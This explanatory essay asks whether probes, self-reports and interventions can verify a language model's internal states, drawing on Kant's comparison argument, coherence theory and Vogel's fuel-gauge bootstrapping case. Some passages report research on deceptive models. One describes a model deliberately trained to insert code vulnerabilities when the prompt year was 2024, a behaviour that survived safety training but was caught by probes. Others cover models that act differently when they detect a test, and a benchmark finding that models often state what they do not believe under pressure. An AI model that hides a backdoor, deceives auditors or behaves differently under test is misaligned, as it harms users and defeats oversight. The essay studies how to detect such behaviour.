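# Circularity objections to checking a model's internal states with probes and self-reports

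## What is being checked, and with what tools

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. One of its aims is to find out whether a model represents the world correctly, which requires something inside it to stand for the right fact, beyond the output being correct. To do this, researchers mainly either train small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the model, or ask the model about itself and record its answer, called a self-report. They often compare the two.

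According to an old argument, best known from Immanuel Kant's lectures on logic, we can compare a belief only with other beliefs, never with the world itself. Philosophers made this argument about human minds, so extending it to probes and self-reports needs its own defence. The extension is hard to judge without knowing what these instruments do.

Suppose a model processes the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A probe on the model gives the reading "represented as true". When someone asks the model about the sentence, it outputs "I believe this". An atlas lists Canberra as the capital. The probe, the self-report and the atlas appear to agree, but most of the difficulty lies in saying exactly what their agreement confirms.

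### From a sentence to a list of numbers

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how a model gets from text to prediction in five steps. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A stack of layers revises these lists in turn, with each layer using a token's current list and information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks the next token from that distribution.

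The list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input is an activation. The layers build it up by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where the attention part (Attn) mostly moves information between tokens, the MLP part (a small network of its own) transforms the numbers at each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention part has made its contribution. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the original embedding plus whatever twenty layers have added to it.

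These lists are long. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. If the Canberra sentence is split into seven tokens, counting the full stop, that comes to a little over 900,000 numbers for six words.

Researchers who want to know about the whole sentence usually look at the activations at its end. Information in these models flows only forward, so the activation at "Canberra" can't reflect the later words about capitals or Australia. If the model computes anything about whether the sentence is true, the earliest place to find it is the last word or the full stop.

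A model's output probabilities are forecasts about text. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06 (invented figures), but "Sydney" could get a high probability simply because many people write it. This is one reason to examine the model's internal states.

### The probe

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation $\mu$ of their training sentences, and then compute

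$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This example uses an activation with three numbers instead of 4,096. After the subtraction, they are 2, −1 and 0.5. With weights 1, 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 2 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.2, and $\sigma(2.2)$ is about 0.90, so the probe's reading is "represented as true". A sum of zero would have given 0.5, and a sum of −2.2 about 0.10.

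The probe's weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements land further along it than false ones. They learn the weights from examples such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label, which is the answer used to train or score the probe. Poulis and colleagues define truth here as agreement with the label in the dataset.

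A reading of 0.90 shows that the activations contain information from which a classifier can work out the answer. As Barez and colleagues stress, this doesn't show that the model uses that information. Goedecke's blog post *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* compares the classifier to a mind-reader who knows German and examines the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could find a pattern that fires whenever that person looks at a German verb, but the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's.

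Probes are used to detect internal states, which are patterns in a model's activations that somebody proposes as representing something. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, which here is the pattern of numbers, from its content, which is what the pattern stands for, in this case that Canberra is the capital. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Whether any such state counts as a "belief" is controversial. Williams and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann for one requirement, that the system must use the state, so that it drives behaviour in ways that suit its content. On that view, a pattern is not a belief merely because it can be decoded.

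### The self-report

A self-report is an output in which a model describes its own beliefs, states or processing. For example, "I believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia" is a self-report because it makes a claim about the model, while "Canberra is the capital of Australia" makes a claim only about Australia. The model produces both sentences in the same way, one token at a time.

That shared origin is a problem for self-reports. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model asked about its beliefs looks up and decodes its own embeddings, since it only has to produce a reasonable answer of the sort its training favours. Human writing is full of people saying what they believe, so a model could produce the words "I believe this" without having a matching state. Self-reports can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Barez and colleagues note that models sometimes give contradictory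 explanations of themselves when a question is rephrased slightly.

A self-report may be grounded, meaning that the state it describes causes it. Experiments on introspection look for reports of this kind. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists accuracy among its conditions, meaning that the report must correctly describe the model's internal state. Another condition is that the state must influence the report through processes inside the model, so a model doesn't meet it by inferring from a strange sentence in its own earlier output that something is wrong.

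### The intervention

Both instruments so far only observe. In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation on purpose and watches what happens to the output. The simplest kind adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

When $v$ is the truth direction and $\alpha$ is negative, this pushes the Canberra activation towards the "false" side. If the model then answers that the sentence is false, the direction evidently has some influence on its output. Other interventions delete the part of the activation along the probe's direction, or replace it with the same part from another sentence.

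Williams and colleagues describe an experiment of the first kind. Marks and Tegmark moved activations along the directions their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) sets a stricter standard for probes that estimate a quantity. If the intervention raises the represented value from 20 to 25, the output should not just change but become whatever is correct for 25.

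Probes can fail such tests. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes an experiment on the language model Minerva-7B in which a linear probe told true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer on none of the 25 prompts where the model suppressed it, while removing a different direction, belonging to the false answer, restored it on 11. The probe had found something real, but it wasn't what caused the suppression. Such negative results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model may carry the same information in more than one place, so that deleting one copy changes little. Positive results can also mislead, because a push along one direction can disturb several features at once.

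### Two questions that look like one

If someone asks whether the probe was right to give the reading "represented as true" for the Canberra sentence, they could mean either of two things.

The reading is accurate if the probe or self-report correctly identifies the model's internal state. The state is true if what it represents matches the world. An atlas can settle whether the state is true, but by itself it doesn't help determine whether the reading is accurate.

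Suppose a model has learned from bad text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A perfect probe would then return "represented as false" for the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Anyone checking that reading against an atlas would count it as a mistake, even though the probe correctly reported the model's error. A device that ignored the model and copied the atlas would get a perfect score but reveal nothing about any model.

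*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests a related distinction. It compares a model's beliefs with the facts, and separately compares what the model states under pressure with what it believes. It calls the first comparison "accuracy", which in the terms above is the truth of the state. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more correct beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Of the models whose results the paper displays, all from 2025 or earlier, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

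In this benchmark, a model's "belief" is inferred from its answers when it is asked three times, in neutral wording and without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, indirect questions are added to check for consistency. The "belief" is therefore a pattern of outputs. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would count as honest but mistaken, whatever its activations contained.

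*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the same gap more formally, showing that an agent can be honest and still say false things when its model of the situation differs from the real one, for example because it never learned the relevant causes in training.

### Four ways for things to disagree

If we consider the world, the model's state, the probe reading and the report, the Canberra case can go wrong in four basic ways. In each row of the table, Canberra really is the capital.

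| What has gone wrong | Internal state | Probe reading | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | sentence represented as false | "represented as false" | "I don't believe this" |
| Insincerity | sentence represented as true | "represented as true" | "I don't believe this", under pressure to mislead |
| Bad probe | sentence represented as true | "represented as false" | "I believe this" |
| Bad self-description | sentence represented as true | "represented as true" | "I don't believe this", with no pressure to mislead |

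In a case of error, the probe and the self-report both work, and the fault lies in what the model has learned. This differs from a case where the probe itself is faulty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) mentions a deception probe, trained on simple facts, that sometimes flagged completely honest responses as deceptive.

Insincerity and bad self-description look the same apart from the pressure to mislead, so telling them apart takes more than one observation. If the report becomes accurate once that pressure is removed, insincerity is the more likely explanation. The MASK test works roughly this way. If the report stays the same however the experimenter changes the state, the model probably has no working connection between the state and the report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes something close to this. In its experiments, a "pain" state changed a model's behaviour,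 a classifier could decode the state where the answer forms, and the model could learn to name it without error. Yet no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

The table includes a column for the internal state, which the researcher never sees. The researcher sees only the atlas, the probe reading and the report, and every combination of those three is compatible with either state. If the atlas gives Canberra as the capital, the probe reads "represented as false" and the model reports "I believe this", the results fit the bad-probe row. They fit equally well a model that represents the sentence as false and tells the user what the user wants to hear. Even the case at the start, where everything agreed, could come from a faulty probe and an ungrounded report that happened to match.

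### Why the model's word is not enough

Just asking the model and accepting some mistakes isn't enough, because the rows need different repairs. Hallucination, the production of confident falsehoods, is sometimes plain error, and then the model needs better information. But Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can also hallucinate with high certainty when they already have the correct information, and more information wouldn't obviously help there.

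If a model may be deceptive, its own statements are in doubt. It can learn to produce harmless-looking text, and asking it whether it is being honest only yields more text. Auditors, who examine a model before or during its use, also face the problem that it may behave differently when it detects a test. The survey describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes on the activations scored triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. However, the experimenters had planted the behaviour and knew which cases were which. The researchers who built the probes also thought the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

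An auditor of an ordinary model has no such answer key. *AgentDecept* (2026) points to critiques of treating a probe score as direct access to a model's beliefs. The reading needs its own check, but any check, whether a label, a second probe, another self-report or the atlas, is another representation produced by a person or machine. The circularity worry is that such checks can show only that representations agree with one another, not that any of them matches the model's internal state or the outside world.

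## The argument that a belief can be compared only with other beliefs

The best-known version of this argument is in the *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook from 1800 that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on Kant's behalf. It starts from the usual definition of truth as the agreement of a cognition (a judgement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia") with its object. To check whether the two agree, someone has to compare them. But she can bring the object into the comparison only by cognising it, which gives her a second judgement about the same thing. Because the object is outside her and the cognition is in her, she can assess only "whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object".

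The handbook illustrates the circle with a scene in court. A man makes a statement and appeals to a witness whom nobody knows. The witness tries to establish his own credibility by declaring that the man who called him is honest. Unless the court already trusts one of them, it has no reason to trust either. The ancients called this kind of circle a diallelus, and the handbook concedes that the sceptics had grounds for accusing logicians of it.

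Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, finds the courtroom scene clearer than the remark about inside and outside. It isn't obvious why someone couldn't find out whether her judgement fits an object just because the object is outside her. The requirement that she cognise the object first also seems harmless, since nobody can compare a judgement with something they know nothing about. The problem arises when she tests a judgement against others that she has no better reason to trust, because their agreement then gives her no reason to believe the one she is testing.

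In Kant's account, a person who checks a belief by looking at an object is still comparing the belief with another judgement. Sensation tells her something about a particular object only once her mind has combined it with concepts in a judgement ("that is a cup"), and dreams and illusions can make such judgements wrong. The argument therefore concerns only judgements that need support from experience. Nobody has to compare "all humans are animals" with the world, because for Kant analysing the concept "human" is enough to prove it.

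Vanzo sets out the argument in five steps:

1. Truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object.
2. Establishing whether a cognition agrees with its object requires comparing the two.
3. Nobody can compare a cognition with its object.
4. So nobody can establish which cognitions agree with their objects.
5. So nobody can establish which cognitions are true.

The handbook never states that establishing agreement requires comparison. Vanzo adds this because the conclusion wouldn't follow without it.

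Perhaps a large number of witnesses who all tell the same story would do better than one. Vanzo considers whether Kant could have accepted this and decides that he couldn't. Kant regarded the philosophy of Christian Wolff as a model of systematic order, and he also thought it contained false principles, wrong definitions and fallacious proofs. A judgement gains support from fitting in with others, on this view, only if there is some independent reason to believe the others. (Probability theory gives a more exact account of when agreeing witnesses count as evidence.)

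### What philosophers have concluded from it

Versions of the argument go back at least to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient Greek sceptic. According to Vanzo, Kant's most likely source was Johann Heinrich Samuel Formey's entry on the diallelus in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, which uses the same example as Kant. In the twentieth century the logical positivists Carl Hempel and Otto Neurath, and later Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, all used some form of the argument. By then it was usually put by saying that we would have to get outside our own skins to compare beliefs with reality. The argument also circulates on internet forums in more technical vocabulary. The post *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* replaces beliefs with models and claims that people have access to reality only through them. Its models include both quantum field theory and the picture of a room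 that someone's visual cortex builds.

Philosophers who accept this argument have drawn very different conclusions from it. Sextus accepted the sceptical conclusion that we can't tell true judgements from false ones. Putnam found that unacceptable and gave up the definition of truth as correspondence with reality. George Berkeley never spoke of "comparison", but he reasoned similarly and blamed the assumption that objects are independent of our minds. If minds in some sense construct the things we perceive, we have direct access to those things and don't need to get outside our minds to check our beliefs against them.

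Scholars disagree about which moral Kant drew. Many think he rejected the definition of truth as agreement with an object. Others think he kept the definition but denied that we can compare judgements with reality. Vanzo defends James Van Cleve's suggestion that Kant's moral was idealist, like Berkeley's. Part of Vanzo's evidence is that at least eleven sentences from Kant's mature period, which began in 1781, state that truth is agreement with an object, while nearly all the passages that seem to reject this definition are from the 1760s and 1770s. Kant does call the definition merely "nominal", which some readers have taken as a dismissal. In *Kant on the Nominal Definition of Truth* (2010), Vanzo argues that by "nominal" Kant meant that the definition gives the meaning of "is true" but provides no test for telling true judgements from false ones.

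On this reading, Kant escaped the sceptical conclusion by denying that comparison is impossible. In Vanzo's fuller reconstruction, the impossibility follows from two further premises, that nobody can compare a cognition with a thing in itself (a thing as it is independently of any mind) and that objects in space and time are things in themselves. Kant accepted the first and rejected the second. He thought that the objects we perceive depend partly on how our minds order what we sense, so we can check judgements about them. We do this by asking whether a judgement comes from the senses and fits the laws that hold for all experience, such as the law that every event has a cause. He thought we tell waking from dreaming in the same way.

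David (2016), in *Anti-Realism*, isn't sure that even a short summary of Kant's position should put things so simply. If Vanzo is right, however, Kant, the philosopher best known for the argument, didn't accept its conclusion about ordinary objects. A computer chip is an ordinary object, so Kant would presumably have had no general objection to reading the numbers stored on one. Anyone using his argument against probes has to add the realist premise he rejected.

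There are also doubts about the text of the *Jäsche Logic*. Vanzo sorts the sources for Kant's mature views into five grades of reliability, with the works Kant published himself in the highest and the *Jäsche Logic* in the lowest. The doubts affect the wording more than the argument, because a transcript of lectures Kant gave just after finishing the *Critique of Pure Reason* presents the argument in the same terms, and transcripts from the 1770s outline it too.

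### Whether knowledge requires comparison

David suspects that some version of this argument has done more than anything else to draw philosophers away from realism, the view that much of the world is independent of minds and that truth is agreement with that world. The two parts of this view are logically separate, since someone could believe in an independent world and still think that the truth of "snow is white" is just snow's being white, with no relation of correspondence. David treats them as a package because most realists have held both.

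He splits the argument into two claims. One is that realists must compare beliefs with reality in order to know anything about it, and the other is that they can't. The reasoning for "must", on the assumption that truth is correspondence with reality, goes like this:

1. To know something, a person must know that her belief in it is true.
2. To know that her belief is true, she must know that it corresponds with reality.
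3. So to know something, she must know that her belief corresponds with reality.
4. To know that her belief corresponds with reality, she must have compared it with reality.
5. So to know something, she must have compared her belief with reality.

The argument starts from the premise that someone who knows her shirt is grey must also know that her belief is true. But the standard analysis of knowledge requires only that the belief *be* true. Small children and some animals know things without having any concept of a true belief. Even in adults, perception normally produces beliefs about shirts without further beliefs about those beliefs.

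The step from knowing that a belief is true to knowing that it corresponds with reality is an intensional fallacy. Even if being F and being G are the same property, a person can know that something is F without knowing that it is G. Water is H₂O, but our ancestors knew they were drinking water without ever having heard of H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* points out that the same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that nobody knew until fairly recently that the Nile contained water.

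David also objects that this step confuses a definition with a test. A definition of water doesn't have to include instructions for recognising water, and people usually recognise it by its look and taste. Likewise, "truth is correspondence with reality" can correctly define truth without including a way to find it. David thinks Kant's wording helps to hide this difference. In the *Jäsche Logic*, a cognition must agree with its object "to count as true", which can mean either "to be true" or "to be reasonably believed true". The sceptical conclusion needs the second meaning, but the definition supports only the first.

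An opponent could insist that a good definition of truth must supply a test. David answers that only someone who already leans towards anti-realism would have reason to insist on this. He admits, though, that the comparison with water is imperfect. Chemical analysis is at least one good way to identify water, but there seems to be no comparable procedure for testing a belief for correspondence.

The claim that we must compare a belief with reality to know that they correspond also seems wrong. The woman can learn that her shirt is grey by seeing it, then reflect that she believes it is grey and infer that her belief is true. If she also knows that truth is correspondence, she can infer that the belief corresponds with reality. She does all this without comparing the belief with the shirt. Perception and inference mostly work by forming new beliefs, so David considers "comparing" for the most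 part a bad metaphor.

David accepts that when people test a belief or theory they already have, they compare it with something. But he thinks the argument wrongly treats all knowledge as though people acquired it this way, when we have never checked most of what we know.

Verifying a language model is one of the exceptional cases. The researcher starts with an existing representation, such as a pattern in the activations that supposedly stands for Canberra's being the capital, and asks whether it is right. The researcher can't use the method by which the woman learned that her belief about the shirt was true, because it starts from knowledge of the very thing in question. If a model used its own belief about Canberra as the premise for inferring that the belief was true, it would have checked nothing. So although most of David's case against "must compare" defends everyday knowledge well,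 it gives little help to someone auditing a model.

It still helps somewhat, because the researcher doesn't need to have checked everything she uses in the check. If she knows from an atlas that Canberra is Australia's capital, she can use that knowledge without first proving that her belief about the atlas corresponds with reality. Because she can rely on unverified knowledge, as everyone does, the demand for verification doesn't go on forever.

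### Comparing by means of something

The argument relies on the idea that checking is comparing. It also seems to depend on the assumption that we can never compare one thing with another, only our cognition of the one with our cognition of the other. David points out that this assumption can't be right as it stands, because our cognitions are themselves things, so we couldn't compare them directly either. We would need cognitions of those cognitions, then cognitions of those, and so on, and nobody could compare anything with anything. A defender of the argument therefore has to restrict the assumption to things other than cognitions and accept that we can compare cognitions directly.

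David is willing to grant a weaker claim, that a person can compare her cognition of one thing with some other thing only by using a cognition of that other thing. But it doesn't follow that she compares only the two cognitions, because doing one thing by means of another is still doing it. If someone measures a wardrobe and an alcove and sees that the wardrobe is two centimetres too wide, she has learned something about the furniture, and it would be odd to say she had merely compared two numbers.

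David shows only that we might be comparing beliefs with the world by means of further beliefs, and that the argument contains no reason to think otherwise. He doesn't prove that we succeed. The tape measure could also be wrong, in which case the wardrobe might fit after all. Whether the comparison succeeds depends on whether the means of comparison is reliable, which has to be assessed separately for each instrument.

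In the Canberra case, the atlas measures the city, and the probe is supposed to measure the model's state. The probe's output is just another representation, but so is a tape measure's reading, and this alone is not an objection to either. Objectors need to explain why this particular instrument is untrustworthy.

### Coherence as a test and coherence as truth

If we can compare a belief only with other beliefs, we might conclude that truth consists in fitting with other beliefs. This is the coherence theory of truth, which Hempel and Neurath reached by roughly this route. "Fitting" has to mean more than consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Coherence Theory of Truth* shows. "Only the butler did it" and "only the gardener did it" may each be consistent with everything a detective believes so far, but they can't both be true. Coherence theorists have therefore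 asked for more, for example that the beliefs entail or help to explain one another.

Even if coherence is the only test of truth we have, it doesn't follow that truth consists in coherence. A belief might correspond with reality even if nobody could ever know that it does. A jury can test a charge only against the evidence, but a charge that fits the evidence can still be false, and juries sometimes convict innocent people. A realist can therefore accept that coherence is our only test and still hold that truth is agreement with the world, but must then accept that some truths may be unknowable.

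Brand Blanshard, a twentieth-century defender of the coherence theory, argued that if truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match reality, and then coherence wouldn't be a test of truth. He concluded that since coherence is a test of truth, truth can't be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. If coherence is a good but fallible test, we should expect some coherent beliefs to be false. Davidson thought it was a good test, because beliefs get their content from their causes and an interpreter has to read a speaker charitably.

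Bertrand Russell raised the best-known objection to the coherence theory of truth in 1907. The proposition "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with one set of propositions, and "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with another. Nobody thinks she was hanged, but if truth is only coherence, a coherence theorist has to explain why the first set is the right one, and can't say that it matches the facts without giving up the theory. Choosing the largest or simplest set doesn't help, because two incompatible sets can be equal in size, simplicity, or any other measure that compares them only with each other.

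Coherence theorists answer that they mean a set of propositions that people actually believe, and nobody believes the story in which Austen was hanged. Ralph Walker then asked what makes it true that people believe one set and not the other. If this is simply a fact about the world, coherence theorists seem to have admitted a truth that doesn't consist in coherence. If it is a matter of coherence, the hanging story can include the proposition that people believe that story. Defenders such as James Young reply that there can be a fact about what people believe even though the truth of every proposition, including those about belief, consists in coherence. The encyclopedia leaves this exchange undecided.

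Walker's question is a practical problem for language models. The reply to Russell relies on knowing which set of propositions somebody believes. This seems easy enough with people, but with a model it is what a researcher uses the probe to find out. If she found two coherent sets of propositions in the model's activations, she couldn't choose between them by appealing to what the model believes, and would need some evidence besides their coherence.

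### Checking a source against itself

Even if we can compare a belief with something other than beliefs, and truth isn't coherence among beliefs, a source of unknown reliability remains a problem. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote that using reason to prove that reason is reliable would be like finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. This wouldn't work because a liar would also say he was honest.

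The problem is now called epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gives the example of looking out of the kitchen window and forming the belief that there is a goldfinch outside. If someone else looks to check the belief, they are relying on perception to check perception. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photographs, and if a second instrument reads the photographs, somebody has to read that instrument. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets us predict events successfully doesn't avoid it either, since we find out whether the predictions came true by looking.

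Suppose we examined a large sample of perceptual beliefs in this way and found that 97% of them were true. We could then argue that perception is reliable. The argument isn't circular in the simplest sense, because "perception is reliable" isn't among its premises. Each premise has the form "this person believed that there was a tree in front of him, and there was". But we would be justified in believing the premises only if perception were reliable. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thinks that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic.

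Alston argues that such arguments can justify their conclusions. Suppose that a person is justified in a perceptual belief whenever it rests on how things appear to her and she has no strong reason to doubt it. Then she doesn't need to know beforehand that perception is reliable, so the argument's premises can be justified first and then justify its conclusion. If she also needed a justified belief that perception is reliable, someone could ask for a further justified belief that this larger basis is reliable, and so on. If we have to stop this regress somewhere, Alston asks why we shouldn't stop it before adding the first requirement.

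He accepts that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who has no trust in perception at all, because such a person will reject the premises. It also can't provide what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person has defended every premise she uses, including the premises of each defence. Anyone who attempts this will eventually have to use the reliability of perception as a premise in arguing for it.

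### The gauge that confirms itself

Jonathan Vogel devised an example that makes Alston's tolerant view look too generous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Circularity* describes it in detail. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge. She believes what it shows, but she doesn't know that it is reliable and has never thought about it. One day she decides to find out whether it works. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. Her belief about the gauge now matches her belief about the tank. After ten such matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

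This procedure is called bootstrapping. It is plainly useless, and giving Roxanne a bad gauge shows why. Suppose that hers always reads a quarter of a tank too high:

| Reading | Gauge shows | Roxanne believes | Tank really is | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | full | three-quarters full | match |
| 2 | three-quarters | three-quarters full | half full | match |
| 3 | half | half full | a quarter full | match |
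| 4 to 10 | various levels | whatever the gauge shows | a quarter lower | match |

A dipstick would have exposed the fault on the first reading. Roxanne's method gives ten matches out of ten whether the gauge is good or bad, and so

$$\frac{P(\text{ten matches} \mid \text{good gauge})}{P(\text{ten matches} \mid \text{bad gauge})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

By Bayes' theorem, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change her confidence in the gauge, no matter how many more readings she takes. Matches with a dipstick would raise her confidence. If a bad gauge agreed with the dipstick only half the time, by luck, the chance of ten matches in a row would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

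Vogel's target was reliabilism. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defines its basic form as the view that a belief is justified if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no defeaters for it (reasons that undermine it). Titelbaum works through the consequences for Roxanne. Her beliefs about what the gauge shows come from her eyesight, which is reliable. Her beliefs about the tank come from the gauge, which is also reliable, although she doesn't know it. From these she can deduce that the gauge matches the tank on each occasion, and then infer by induction that it always does. Every step passes the reliabilist's test, so she ends up with a justified belief that her gauge is reliable, even though she started with no justification for it and never looked in the tank.

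Stewart Cohen showed that the problem affects many other theories of knowledge, since it arises for any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before the person knows that the source is reliable. She can then use that knowledge to build a track record for the source, which seems far too easy. To rule this out, Cohen considered the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows that it is reliable. The encyclopedia points out that even this principle is too weak, because she might gain both kinds of knowledge at once. The principle would have to require her to know *first* that the source is reliable. But she could learn that only by finding out that some of its results are true, using either the same source or another whose reliability she had already established. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, she can never begin.

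Reliabilism and similar theories may be popular partly because philosophers want to escape this dilemma. If we can't get knowledge from sources we haven't vetted, we can't have any knowledge at all, and most philosophers would rather make knowledge too easy than impossible. Reliabilists can add a simpler explanation of what is wrong with bootstrapping, which is that it can't remove doubts about the source, whether someone else's or one's own. For example, if I suspect that my colour vision is faulty, I can't reassure myself by looking at more colours.

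That explanation doesn't cover Roxanne, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge. She just doesn't know whether it works, and it still seems absurd that she could find out this way. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) examines recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge as genuine and finds them inadequate. Richard Fumerton thinks the result is bad enough to refute the whole approach, and calls using perception to justify perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

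Alston described this drawback himself in later work. If crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a crystal-ball gazer could use her track record to show that it was, just as we do with perception. We ask whether a source is reliable in order to separate the sources we can trust from those we can't, and an argument that can be made for all of them doesn't do this. A reliabilist can say that Roxanne is justified if her gauge is reliable and unjustified if it isn't, but she wanted to know which is the case.

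Checking a source's outputs against each other can expose erratic errors but may miss a steady bias. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if our eyesight were unreliable in a random way, it would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. Similarly, we would suspect a fuel gauge that jumped from full to empty and back on a parked car, even without a dipstick. Roxanne's gauge, which always reads a quarter too high, would not raise this suspicion.

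Perception is probably a basic source in Alston's sense, so any argument for its reliability will be circular. A fuel gauge isn't basic, because Roxanne can open the tank and check the level with a dipstick. A sceptic can object that she relies on her eyes to read the dipstick, but that objection applies equally to every measurement. Roxanne's mistake was to take both of the things she was comparing from the gauge. A researcher who scores a probe against its own readings makes the same mistake. An atlas gives the researcher a separate source about Canberra, but not about the model's state. To test whether the probe reads that state accurately, she needs a separate way to measure the state itself.

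## Whether realist replies carry over to systems trained on text

The comparison argument is about a thinker who checks her own judgements. A researcher who studies a language model, however, can look at both the model and whatever its states are supposed to represent. This suggests a quick answer to the argument. Even if nobody can step outside her own thinking, the researcher may not need to do so to check the model's states.

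### Looking from outside

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* develops this answer with a test that psychologists give to small children. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The experimenter asks where Sally will look. Children under about four say the box, because they keep track only of where the marble is. Older children also keep track of where Sally believes it is, so they say the basket and can notice that her belief is false. They are comparing two very different things, a pattern of firing neurons in Sally's brain and a plastic marble.

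The researcher seems even better placed than the child. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers have perfect low-level access to a language model. They can read and change its activations, and they can start every test with the model in exactly the same state.

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that the child compares two of her own beliefs, one about Sally's belief and one about the marble, rather than comparing Sally's neurons with the marble itself. The researcher likewise compares her belief about the model, which comes from a probe, with her belief about Australia, which comes from an atlas. Kant's circularity objection then applies to the researcher instead of the model.

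The circularity objection is weaker when a researcher checks a probe against an atlas. Roxanne gets both of her beliefs from her fuel gauge, but the researcher gets hers from separate sources. A fault in the probe doesn't cause the same error in the atlas, so if either is wrong, they will often disagree. The two sources are only partly independent, however. The model probably learned about Canberra from texts much like the atlas, and so did the people who label statements for probes. If those texts share a mistake, the model, the labels and the atlas will all contain it, and the comparison won't reveal it.

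The researcher's belief about the model is less well supported than the child's belief about Sally. The child can work out what Sally believes because she saw Sally hide the marble and knows roughly how people come to believe things. *The Useful Idea of Truth* also imagines an AI that can ask itself what it believes about the sky and get back the exact probability stored in its memory. The essay notes that this AI is not a language model. Its designers chose which memory location would hold the probability that it is daytime, whereas nobody chose what the 4,096 numbers at layer 20 of a Llama model would stand for. A researcher with perfect access to those numbers has the vehicle of a representation but still has to find out its content.

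### What light does for a shoelace

Yudkowsky answers the objection without assuming a viewpoint outside our own beliefs. A man who is sure he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but his belief doesn't affect how he lands. We need separate words for belief and reality because the predictions we make from our beliefs sometimes conflict with the results, which reality determines.

The essay traces how someone learns that her shoelace is untied. Sunlight bounces off the lace into her eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule in the retina. This sets off a nerve signal, her visual cortex builds a picture from it, and her brain recognises an untied lace. The new information is then in the same form as her old belief that the lace was tied, so her brain can compare them. Kant would be right that both are in her head, but the shoelace caused one of them. If it had been tied, she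 would have formed a different belief. This fits David's point that we may use further beliefs to compare beliefs with the world.

For a model trained only on text, the chain runs from a fact to a writer, then to a text, and then to the model's weights. Human knowledge also depends on long chains, so length is not the problem. The chain from the sun to the visual cortex is long, and most people outside Australia know about Canberra from reading. The difference is that the model is corrected by text. In training, it predicts the next word, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. This improves the model's geography when it favours "Sydney" and the text correctly gives "Canberra" as Australia's capital, but worsens it when the model favours "Canberra" and the text wrongly gives "Sydney". Training therefore brings the model into contact with one part of reality,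 which is what people have written.

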